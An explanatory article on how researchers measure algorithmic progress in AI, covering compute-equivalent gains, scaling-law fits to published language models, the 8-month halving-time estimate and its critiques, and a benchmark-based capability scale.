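# Measuring algorithmic progress in AI since 2017: a few breakthroughs or steady refinement?

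## What does it mean for an algorithm to be worth more compute?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Most of the evidence concerns language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn by predicting text. These models have improved since 2017 partly because developers use far more computing power to train them, and partly because each unit of computing power achieves more than it used to. The added efficiency comes partly from better model designs and training procedures and partly from better training data, and the term "algorithmic progress" conventionally covers both.

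Nobody knows precisely how fast this progress is. The research organisation Epoch AI collected estimates for language models and found central values between 3-fold and 20-fold a year, with error bars from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Researchers also disagree about whether the gains came from a few large inventions, many small ones, or growing budgets that made older inventions more valuable. Both disputes depend on a few measuring conventions.

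### Training compute

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions a procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

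For language models a simple rule gives a good approximation:

C = 6ND

Training compute, C, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the 6 by counting operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes 2, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds 4. A model with a billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

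The rule omits some smaller computations. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, while *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives 5.76 × 10^23. The rule's estimate is about an eighth too low, which hardly matters when comparing quantities that differ by factors of ten or a thousand. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 FLOP, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

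The compute count normally covers only the final training run. It excludes failed runs and the experiments that led to the training recipe, a limitation Hernandez and Brown (2020) acknowledge for their own figures in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. A technique can therefore seem to require little compute even if finding it took an enormous amount of experimentation.

### Two yardsticks of performance

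Researchers usually measure a language model in training by its loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over text held back from training. A lower loss means the model predicts the next token better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token. Some publications call this loss the log-perplexity.

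Loss cannot fall to zero, because even an ideal reader could not predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a minimum loss of 1.69 from a fit to their data. This minimum depends on the text and on how the software splits it into tokens, so losses from two laboratories are comparable only if both used the same text and split it the same way.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. Benchmarks come closer to what users care about, but each one works only over a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and a far worse one both score 0%. Most benchmarks also lose their value within a few years because the leading models get nearly everything right.

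Loss and benchmark scores also capture different stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and loss measures how well it does so. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that led to good results. Post-training can greatly raise benchmark scores without changing the pretraining loss. According to IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 is much more capable. A study that relies on loss will miss that kind of improvement.

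### From the LSTM to the Transformer

Two network designs come up often in this literature. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the standard design for language before 2017. It reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of what it has read. The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, uses a mechanism called attention, which lets each position in the text draw directly on every earlier one. It can also process all the positions in a passage at once during training, which suits modern chips. Nearly every leading language model since has been a Transformer.

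### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, amount of data or training compute. The basic version for compute is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where E is the floor, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. If one subtracts the floor and plots the rest against compute, with both axes logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line with slope −α.

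The slope is shallow. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without a floor and found an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. If that relationship held, halving the loss would require about a million times the compute. Their trends held over several orders of magnitude, which is why so many people extrapolate from such curves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, cautions that the slope varies between experimental set-ups and that the law is a local empirical fit with no theorem behind it.

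A scaling law also assumes that developers use compute well. Since C = 6ND, the same compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the best split and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used about the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of benchmarks. Studies of algorithmic progress count a better training recipe like this as a better algorithm, even though the network design had barely changed.

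### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose an established method follows the law L = 1.7 + (C/10^20)^(−0.1), where L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. With 10^20 FLOP it reaches a loss of 2.70. Someone changes the method, trains again with the same compute, and gets 2.55. An improvement of 0.15 means little to anyone who does not work with such curves, and it is hard to compare with, say, four more points on a mathematics test. The improvement is easier to interpret when converted into compute. The old method would have needed about 5 × 10^20 FLOP to reach 2.55, five times what the new method used, and this factor of five is called the compute-equivalent gain.

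Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, describe a method that compares performance at compute C with and without the improvement, estimates the compute C′ at which the old method would match the improved result, and divides C′ by C. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, start from the old method's compute instead. If the old method uses compute C, the new one matches it with C/f(C), and f(C) is the gain. In the example, the new method would reach the old loss of 2.70 with 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

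On a graph with compute on the horizontal axis, both descriptions mean that the whole curve shifts left by a factor of five. They agree as long as the curve keeps its shape. If the new method also changes the slope, the gain varies with compute, so Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function of C.

In 2014, an LSTM system used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to reach a certain score on English-to-French translation. Three years later, the Transformer surpassed that score with roughly one-sixtieth of the compute, by OpenAI's count.

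That comparison was possible because both systems existed and reached about the same score. Often the older method never ran at the scale in question, so the researcher has to extend its curve beyond the data. Because the curve is so flat, small errors in the loss produce proportionally larger errors in the estimated gain. In the worked example, a loss of 2.54 instead of 2.55 would have raised the gain from about 5.1 to 5.7. An error in the exponent changes the estimate far more over a long extrapolation.

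Davidson and colleagues often avoid the extrapolation by settling for a lower bound. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on mathematics benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the tools were worth more than 20× on those benchmarks. The same method gave a lower bound of only 7× on question answering. Toolformer was not necessarily as useful overall as a model with 20 or 7 times the compute, because extra training compute tends to help with everything, while a calculator helps only with some tasks. A compute-equivalent gain is specific to the measure of performance and to the older method used for comparison, called the reference algorithm.

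### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date or method. In the worked example, a run of 10^20 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 5 × 10^20 FLOP relative to the old method. OpenAI has compared this adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, because a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012.

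Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate on this basis. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and over the same years image classifiers came to need 25 times less compute to reach a fixed accuracy. Multiplying the two gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this part of their paper speculative, and it does rely heavily on one number from image recognition. They suspected that 25 was too low, because this kind of measurement can start only once some system has reached the capability, so it leaves out the advances that first made the capability feasible. They guessed that scaling up an earlier game-playing program to the level of AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute or more.

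An algorithm that achieves the same result with less compute can usually also achieve a better result with the same compute. One exception is training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which can match an existing capability with very little compute. Epoch AI notes that this does not help a laboratory go beyond what its largest budget could already reach.

### Chips, prices and the cost of running a model

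The main advantage of measuring in FLOP is that the number of operations doesn't depend on the speed of the chip. The dollar price of training can fall for reasons other than better algorithms. In a public competition, entrants cut the price of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. According to Hernandez and Brown, the FLOP needed for that accuracy had fallen only about tenfold over a longer period. The rest of the saving came from better hardware, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of each chip.

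Measuring algorithmic progress by operation count misses software improvements that leave the count unchanged. FlashAttention, for example, organises the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data, which saves time and energy but does not reduce the number of FLOP. By the usual definition it contributes nothing to algorithmic progress, even though it makes training runs cheaper.

Running a finished model, called inference, takes compute beyond what was used in training. Inference takes roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token, so Chinchilla needs about a quarter as much compute to run as Gopher, even though training the two took about the same amount. Developers who expect many users may train a small model on more text than would make the best use of training compute, because they can recover the extra compute through savings at inference. Measuring training compute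 alone therefore understates the efficiency of their methods.

### Why the shares are logarithmic

Compute-equivalent gains multiply. If one change halves the compute a recipe needs and another cuts the remainder to a third, together they reduce it to a sixth. Hardware gains multiply with algorithmic ones in the same way, so twice the FLOP with a method three times as efficient gives six times the effective compute.

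Because efficiency gains multiply, the share of progress credited to each innovation depends on the order in which they are counted. For example, ten small innovations worth 1.26× each make about 10× together, and a large one worth 100× brings the total to about 1,000×. If the large one comes first, it raises efficiency from 1 to 100 and the small ones then raise it from 100 to 1,000, so the large one seems to have supplied a tenth of the increase. If the small ones come first, they raise efficiency from 1 to 10 and the large one raises it from 10 to 1,000, which is 99% of the increase.

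Logarithms remove the problem because they turn products into sums. In base 10, the logarithm of 100 is 2, the logarithm of 10 is 1, and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. The large innovation therefore supplies two thirds of the progress, and the ten small ones together supply a third, or about 3% each, whatever order they arrive in. When a study attributes a percentage of progress to an innovation, that percentage is nearly always a share of this kind.

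The same arithmetic can divide progress between compute and algorithms. Hernandez and Brown estimate gains of 300,000× from compute and 25× from efficiency, which makes the algorithmic share about a fifth. This share doesn't show how much of the progress algorithms caused. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* explains that researchers need room to experiment, so without the growth in compute they might never have achieved the efficiency gains.

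Multiplying the gains from separate improvements only approximates their combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements one at a time and got a product of 21.7×, but the complete package, tested against the old LSTM, was worth 7.9×. Improvements can overlap, in which case the product overstates their combined gain.

### Incremental or transformational?

People who ask whether progress has been incremental or transformational tend to run three questions together, and the answers can come apart.

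One question is how concentrated the gains were, meaning what share of the total gain, in logarithms, came from the few largest innovations. In the example above, a single innovation supplied two thirds, which is fairly concentrated. Thirty changes worth 1.26× each would also multiply to about 1,000×, but with no concentration.

Another question is whether the compute needed for a given performance falls a little every year, as the price of computing did under Moore's law, or in jumps with long periods of little change between them. We can't tell from the timing alone whether the gains came from a few inventions or many. Thirty small changes that all appear in one new model would look like a jump on a graph, while a single invention can produce a smooth line if laboratories adopt it gradually, or if it becomes more valuable as they train larger models.

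An innovation can also make it possible to use more compute than the old method could exploit. A compute-equivalent gain measured on small models can miss this benefit completely. Some changes save few operations but keep large training runs from breaking down, and methods for spreading one run over many chips make such runs practical without reducing the FLOP count. Other innovations lower the loss by more, relative to their predecessors, as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls these "scale-dependent". In the extreme case, the old method's loss curve flattens out and no finite amount of compute would let it match the new method, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

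## What does the record of published models show?

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a performance level that a past model reached and track how much compute later models needed to reach it. This requires only a handful of models and no theory of how loss depends on compute. But the result depends heavily on the level chosen, so researchers have since tried to avoid that choice by fitting one formula to hundreds of published models.

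### Matching an old result with less compute

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 set off the present wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of later networks until each reached that score. They calculated the total operations by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and the number of passes. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 1.7× a year. Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient over the same period.

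Five networks held the efficiency record in succession after AlexNet. The first, GoogLeNet, used more than two and a half times as many operations per pass but needed 11 times fewer passes, for a net gain of 4.3×. On a log scale, that step accounts for about 39% of the total 44× gain, and the other four account for between 5% and 25% each. The gains look fairly concentrated, but each network combined several ideas, and Hernandez and Brown had mostly indirect evidence about which ideas mattered.

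The measured gain also depended on details of the training recipe. Many of the later networks reached AlexNet's score at exactly the 31st pass, when the standard recipe abruptly cut the size of the adjustments to the parameters. Hernandez and Brown made that cut gradual, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully changing final accuracy. AlexNet had come within a fraction of a percentage point of its final score after 62 of its 90 passes. If its training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30× instead of 44×.

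The Transformer's 61× saving in translation is also their figure. It is measured against seq2seq, an LSTM system from 2014, and means that the compute needed halved every six months over three years. Against GNMT, a stronger LSTM system that Google introduced in 2016, the saving was only 9×. The 61× therefore includes progress that LSTM systems had already made.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) objected in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the choice of performance level largely determines the measured rate of algorithmic progress. An early network can reach an easy level with a modest increase in compute, so better algorithms get little credit. But it might need practically unlimited compute to reach a level close to the current record, in which case algorithms get nearly all the credit.

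Their own estimates for ImageNet show how much this matters. The compute required for 60% accuracy, counting only the network's single best guess, halved every 7.7 months. For 80% it halved every 6.7 months, and for 88%, close to the best results of the time, every 0.67 months. The longest and shortest halving times differ by a factor of about 11, but they correspond to annual improvements of about 3× and an implausible 250,000× or so.

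The estimated halving time changes most at the highest accuracy levels. That may be why Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 17 months at a second level, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, which is almost the same as their result for AlexNet. A moderately demanding level seems to give a reasonably reliable estimate, at least for images, but estimates at levels near the record can vary widely.

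Erdil and Besiroglu used models at every level of performance. They fitted a formula that relates accuracy to compute, data and publication date, and estimated that the compute required for image classification halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They then applied the same approach to language models.

### One formula for 231 language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected test results published from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and on Penn Treebank, an older corpus. Researchers had reported scores on these texts for years, which makes it possible to compare a recurrent network from 2012 with a Transformer from 2023. The dataset covered over 400 models from around 200 papers, including 25 models that the team tested itself. About 231 models had the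 test loss, publication date, parameter count and training data size that the analysis required. To keep papers that reported many models from dominating, the main analysis used at most three models from each paper.

The analysis starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which treats model size and data separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L, E, N and D mean the same as before. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. Ho and colleagues then suppose that better methods make each parameter and each token go further as the years pass. They replace N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially:

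N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the annual growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Substituting them into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−αa(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−βb(Y − Y₀))

Training compute is about 6ND, so the two rates, a and b, add. The compute needed for a given loss therefore halves every ln 2/(a + b) years.

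Most of the result comes from the data term. In the preprint's central fit, a year of progress lowers that term by about 3.5%. Because the fitted exponent β is only 0.040, extra text lowers the term very slowly, and a developer who relied on text alone would need about 2.5 times as much of it to get the same reduction. The parameter term adds only about 6% a year. Together the two give a halving time of 8.7 months, close to the preprint's median of 8.4 months over many resampled versions of its data.

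The estimated rate of progress is how fast the loss falls with time divided by how fast it falls with scale. Both slopes are small, so a modest error in the second changes the estimate a lot. The split of progress between parameters and data is also unreliable. In resampled fits, a higher estimate for one comes with a lower estimate for the other, and only the sum is reasonably stable.

### How they chose the formula

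The team tried around 90 variants. Some allowed each test collection its own constants or its own rate of progress, and some allowed the exponents to change over time. To compare the variants, the team fitted each one to all the models but one, predicted the loss of the missing model, and repeated this for every model. They chose a variant, model 7, that gives each test collection its own A and B but uses the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. It explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out models' losses. A more complicated variant did slightly better, but it produced a separate rate for each collection.

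Model 7 has no floor on loss, because the data were too poor to estimate one. It also assumes that each innovation saves the same proportion of parameters or data at every scale. Variants whose exponents changed over time predicted almost as well, explaining 88% to 91% of the variation, so the record isn't enough to tell whether new methods shifted the loss curve sideways or made it steeper.

The models' losses are not perfectly comparable. About 13% of the models had trained on some of the test text, but a fit that left them out gave nearly the same halving time. A bigger concern is the change from whole words to pieces of words as tokens. In one older LSTM, that change cut perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, by about 30%. A year of algorithmic progress cuts perplexity by only an estimated 10% or so, so a change in how software splits text can look like three years of progress. A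 separate fit that allowed for differences in vocabulary gave a halving time of 8.0 months, which suggests that the effect on the overall trend was small. Later models could also draw on more of the preceding text. By a rough estimate, this reduced the loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did.

The definition of training data mattered more than any of this. Model 7 counts the tokens in the dataset. Counting every token seen in training, including repeats, lowered the median halving time from 8.4 to 3.5 months, with an interval from 1.4 to 20.9. That fit excluded around 90 models because their number of passes over the data was unknown. Keeping those models and assuming a single pass gave 9.1 months.

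### Eight months, give or take

The headline estimate is that the required compute halved about every 8 months. Ho and colleagues gave an interval of 5 to 14 months in their March 2024 preprint, and 2 to 22 months in the version that appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Several other results changed between the two versions.

| Estimate | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
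|---|---|---|
| Halving time, model 7 | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Halving time, several variants pooled | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) |
| Gain from the Transformer, at 10^25 FLOP | 7.2× (3.3 to 45.7) | 9.6× (4.3 to 34.5) |
| Gain from Chinchilla scaling | 1.75× to 4× | 1.25× to 1.6× |

The interval in the abstract widened mostly because Ho and colleagues changed which interval they reported there. The preprint's "5 to 14" covers only the uncertainty within model 7, whereas "2 to 22" also covers uncertainty about which formula is right. The preprint's pooled interval was already almost as wide. The wider interval is the fairer summary because several formulas fit about equally well, though Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates it includes.

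A halving time of 8 months means that efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.83, each year. Later writers usually cite this as "3× a year". The interval from 2 to 22 months corresponds to growth of 64× to about 1.5× a year.

### Where the 22,000× comes from

In the study's best-known result, Ho and colleagues extended their trend from 2014 to 2023 and concluded that algorithmic progress had improved performance as much as about 22,000 times more compute would have. That is 14.4 doublings in nine years, or one every 7.5 months, which matches the pooled estimate. At 8 months each, the doublings would take 9.6 years. The trend starts in 2014 because the earliest model in the data with known training compute dates from that year. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same total for 2012 to 2023, which would imply a slower rate of one doubling about every nine months.

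Compounding makes the total much less certain than the rate. Model 7's estimate in the preprint, 8.4 months per halving, compounds to about 7,400× over nine years. The estimate for the same model in the NeurIPS version, 6.1 months, compounds to about 210,000×. The slow end of the pooled interval gives a total of only 28×.

Nobody has observed a gain of 22,000×, and Ho and colleagues note that their data contain no gain of even 10,000×. They would not expect to find one, because it would take an early model trained with enormous compute and a later one that matched it with very little. They also warn that some innovations may help only large models, while older designs such as the LSTM can be more efficient at small scale. The 22,000× figure therefore doesn't mean that today's methods could match a large 2014-style model with very little compute. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to reconstruct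 the total by experiment and found that most of it depended on scale.

### What the Transformer and Chinchilla were worth

To estimate what the Transformer contributed, Ho and colleagues added a term that lowers the predicted loss by a fixed proportion if a model is a Transformer. Their data included 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs. In the preprint, the Transformer lowered the loss by 4.6%, which they converted into a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2×; in the final version, the figures are 5.4% and 9.6×. They describe the gain as nearly two years of algorithmic progress and about 23% of the nine-year total on a logarithmic scale. This description fits both versions, because two years of progress comes to 8× if the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months.

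Later literature sometimes gives a much larger number. Gundlach and colleagues credit the 2024 study with a 60× gain for the move from LSTMs to Transformers, but the figure of that size in the study is Hernandez and Brown's 61×, which Ho and colleagues cite as an example from translation. The 61× conflicts less with the 9.6× from the statistical fit than it seems to, because it measures the Transformer against a system three years older. Hernandez and Brown's comparison with GNMT, which was only one year older, gives 9×. That agreement is partly luck, since the tasks differ and the fit's interval runs from 4.3× to 34.5×.

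The preprint estimated the compute saved by Chinchilla scaling, the practice of increasing parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, from two scaling laws rather than from its data on published models. It found the best loss for each compute budget under the older law, by Kaplan and colleagues, and calculated how much less compute would reach that loss under the newer one, by Hoffmann and colleagues. The saving was 1.75× for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4× for one the size of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Epoch AI, where most of the authors worked, summarised this as 8 to 16 months of progress, equivalent to a saving of 2× to 4×.

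That summary is out of date because the NeurIPS version reduced the estimated saving from Chinchilla scaling to between 1.25× and 1.6×, or only about three to five months of progress at the same rate. On a log scale, the revised figures make the Transformer's contribution several times as large as that of Chinchilla scaling, and the two together explain less than a third of the estimated total. The rest would have to come from other changes, including better data, or from errors in the estimate.

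The study provides little evidence on whether those other changes arrived steadily, because its formula assumes a constant rate. It did test for a single change of pace, with a separate fit for each possible break year from 2016 to 2020. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017 than before, but a break in any other year made little difference. Data from before 2017 are sparse, and the study does not treat the result as strong evidence of a speed-up, so it is also weak evidence that the Transformer caused one.

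### Compute grew faster still

Algorithmic efficiency contributed less than training compute to the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute grew about a million-fold while algorithmic efficiency grew 22,000-fold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a log scale, training compute accounts for 58% of that growth. Their chart instead shows training compute growing 17 million-fold, which would raise its share to about 62%.

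They also estimated how much each factor improved the models' predictions. They took an older and a newer model, changed the inputs to the fitted formula one at a time, and recorded how much each change lowered the predicted perplexity. Because the result depends on the order of the changes, they averaged over all possible orders, a method called Shapley decomposition. Larger models and more data accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, and better algorithms for 5% to 40%.

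The share of performance gains due to algorithms fell over time, from about 44% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM to only about 7% between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3. *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), quotes Tamay Besiroglu's preferred explanation, which is that algorithms kept improving at a roughly constant rate while developers increased compute much faster. Algorithmic progress does not appear to have slowed after the Transformer, since its estimated rate did not fall after 2018 and if anything rose slightly.

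These shares can't show how important any single invention was. The formula behind them represents algorithmic progress only by publication date, so the Transformer counts as two years of average progress, however good the design was. Algorithms' share of only 18% between the LSTM of 2016 and the Transformer of 2018 is therefore not evidence that the new design hardly mattered.

### What if better methods go with bigger budgets?

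The formula also assumes that everyone who publishes in a given year has equally good methods. This is false, and *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that the assumption can distort the estimated rate in either direction. Developers decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments, so scale and method quality are likely to be correlated among models of the same year. The data include only scale.

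If the best-funded developers also have the best methods, their models do well for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole advantage to scale. This overstates the effect of scale, so a year of better methods looks equivalent to a smaller increase in scale than it really is, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. The estimate is too high in the opposite case, where a developer with better methods stops at a modest size because its model is already ahead. Whitfill considers both cases plausible and doesn't claim to know which prevails.

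The distortion could be large. Whitfill simulated results for the dataset sizes and publication dates in the 2024 study, setting the true growth in data efficiency at 45% a year. The standard fit estimated 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and quality of method was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill cautions that these numbers depend on how much developers' methods are assumed to differ.

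Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that hold the method fixed, and so avoid the problem, give a data exponent β of around 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. Since β is in the denominator of the rate, the larger value would make progress about nine times slower. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. If the ninefold correction applied to the whole rate, the halving time would rise from 8 months to six years, annual progress would fall from 2.83× to about 1.12×, and the 22,000× gain would shrink to about 3×.

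A correction that large is hard to believe. The experimental exponent describes how fast the loss approaches its floor, but model 7 has no floor, and leaving out the floor makes any exponent look smaller. For example, on a curve with a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.1, when the total loss is 2.7 it falls as if the exponent were 0.037. Leaving out the floor also makes the effect of time look smaller by about the same proportion, so the ratio between the exponent and the effect of time need not change much. Some of the ninefold gap may therefore not affect the estimated rate of progress.

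Ho and colleagues had noticed the gap themselves. They doubted that the missing floor explained much of it, because a version of the formula with a floor produced similar exponents. But that version estimated the floor for WikiText-103 at about zero, so it hardly tested the effect of including one. They thought the range of their data was a more likely cause. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and over most of that range the curves of Kaplan and colleagues and of Hoffmann and colleagues have similar slopes despite their very different exponents.

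The older method of matching a fixed result also suggests faster progress than the ninefold correction would allow. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues tracked the compute that later models needed to match Megatron-LM, a large Transformer from Nvidia, and found that it halved every 11.7 months. For ALiBi, a later Transformer variant, it halved every 16.6 months. These halving times correspond to efficiency gains of 2.0× and 1.7× a year, and calculating them doesn't require an exponent. Each estimate rests on a few models and has the threshold problem that Erdil and Besiroglu described, so they are weak evidence for a precise rate, but a halving time of six years would be very hard to reconcile with them.

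Whitfill suggests running experiments in which the researcher assigns the compute or the algorithm, or finding cases where a developer's compute changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its methods. More data of the same kind would not help, because compute would still be correlated with the quality of developers' methods.

Anson Ho, the study's first author, accepted the criticism in a later newsletter for Epoch AI, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks efficiency grows several-fold a year, because other methods, including estimates from benchmarks of recent models, also give fast rates. Whitfill had also found a bug in the study's code, but it made little difference to the results. Ho's updated table keeps the central estimate of 3× a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5× to 64×.

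## How fast has the compute needed for a given benchmark score fallen?

Published losses are of little help after 2023, because the companies that train the leading models each use their own text and tokenizers. Estimates for recent models use benchmark scores instead, but models approach the maximum score on any single benchmark too soon for it to show a long trend.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

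In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues got around this by joining many benchmarks into a single scale. They gave each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

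On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts a score of σ(3 × (1.60 − 2)) = σ(−1.2), or 23%, for GPT-4 and σ(1.95), or 88%, for GPT-5. On a much harder test, with a difficulty of 4 and the same slope, they would score 0.1% and 1.7%. On WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, they would score 83% and 93%. The capability gap is always 1.05 units, but the scores differ widely only on the first test.

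The formula can also be used to calculate a model's capability from its score. A model that scores 70% on the test of difficulty 2 has a capability of 2 + ln(0.7/0.3)/3, or about 2.28, which is close to OpenAI's o3-mini. Two models can therefore be placed on the same scale without having taken the same test. If an old model took only easy tests and a new one took only hard tests, the scores of intermediate models that took both kinds show how far apart the tests are in difficulty.

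Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three or fewer scores. They adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Only differences between capability and difficulty affect the predictions, so they fixed WinoGrande's values as a reference point.

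The fit uses no dates or compute figures, yet the capability of the best models rises fairly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A single number doesn't capture some specialisation. For example, Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and worse on one test that uses images.

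Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses different units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI also reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An average over the whole period would not show this acceleration.

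### From capability to compute

A rising capability score could come from better methods or from more compute. To separate them, Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises with the natural logarithm of training compute, F_m:

C_m = k log F_m + b

k is how much a model's capability rises with a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year and k stays the same, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

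Estimating k requires models that share a training recipe but differ in compute. The public data were good enough for only three such families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. With k fixed, b could be calculated for every model that had a compute estimate. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The main estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

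These estimates depend on k. Taken separately, the three model families give annual rates of 5×, 4× and 20×, with 95% intervals that together span 1× to 50×. LLaMA 3.1 is the outlier, with a k of 0.12. Ho and colleagues don't know why and trust this value less than the others, but they had no strong reason to drop it. Closing the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 with compute alone would require about 500 times as much compute at the average k, 190 times at LLaMA 2's k of 0.20, and over 6,000 times at LLaMA 3.1's.

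To avoid depending on 12 Llama models, they also estimated k from every model with known compute. This gave a larger k of 0.22 and a slower rate of 2.7× a year. That rate is probably too low, because later models had both more compute and better methods, and a fit that ignores dates attributes the effect of both to compute.

A further version adds the release date to the equation and fits all the terms at once by ordinary least squares. It gives a fall of about 20× a year in the compute needed for a given score, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×. The implied k is about 0.12, as low as LLaMA 3.1's. But compute and release date rise together, so their effects are hard to separate, and the interval reflects only part of that uncertainty.

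The third approach, direct observation, doesn't require k. Ho and colleagues took a band of capability 0.3 units wide, found the first model in it, and looked for later models there that had used successively less compute. Where at least three models qualified, they fitted a line. The ten resulting estimates of the annual reduction in compute ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. These estimates aren't independent, because the bands overlap. The two largest, 300× and 400×, come from bands that share two thirds of their width.

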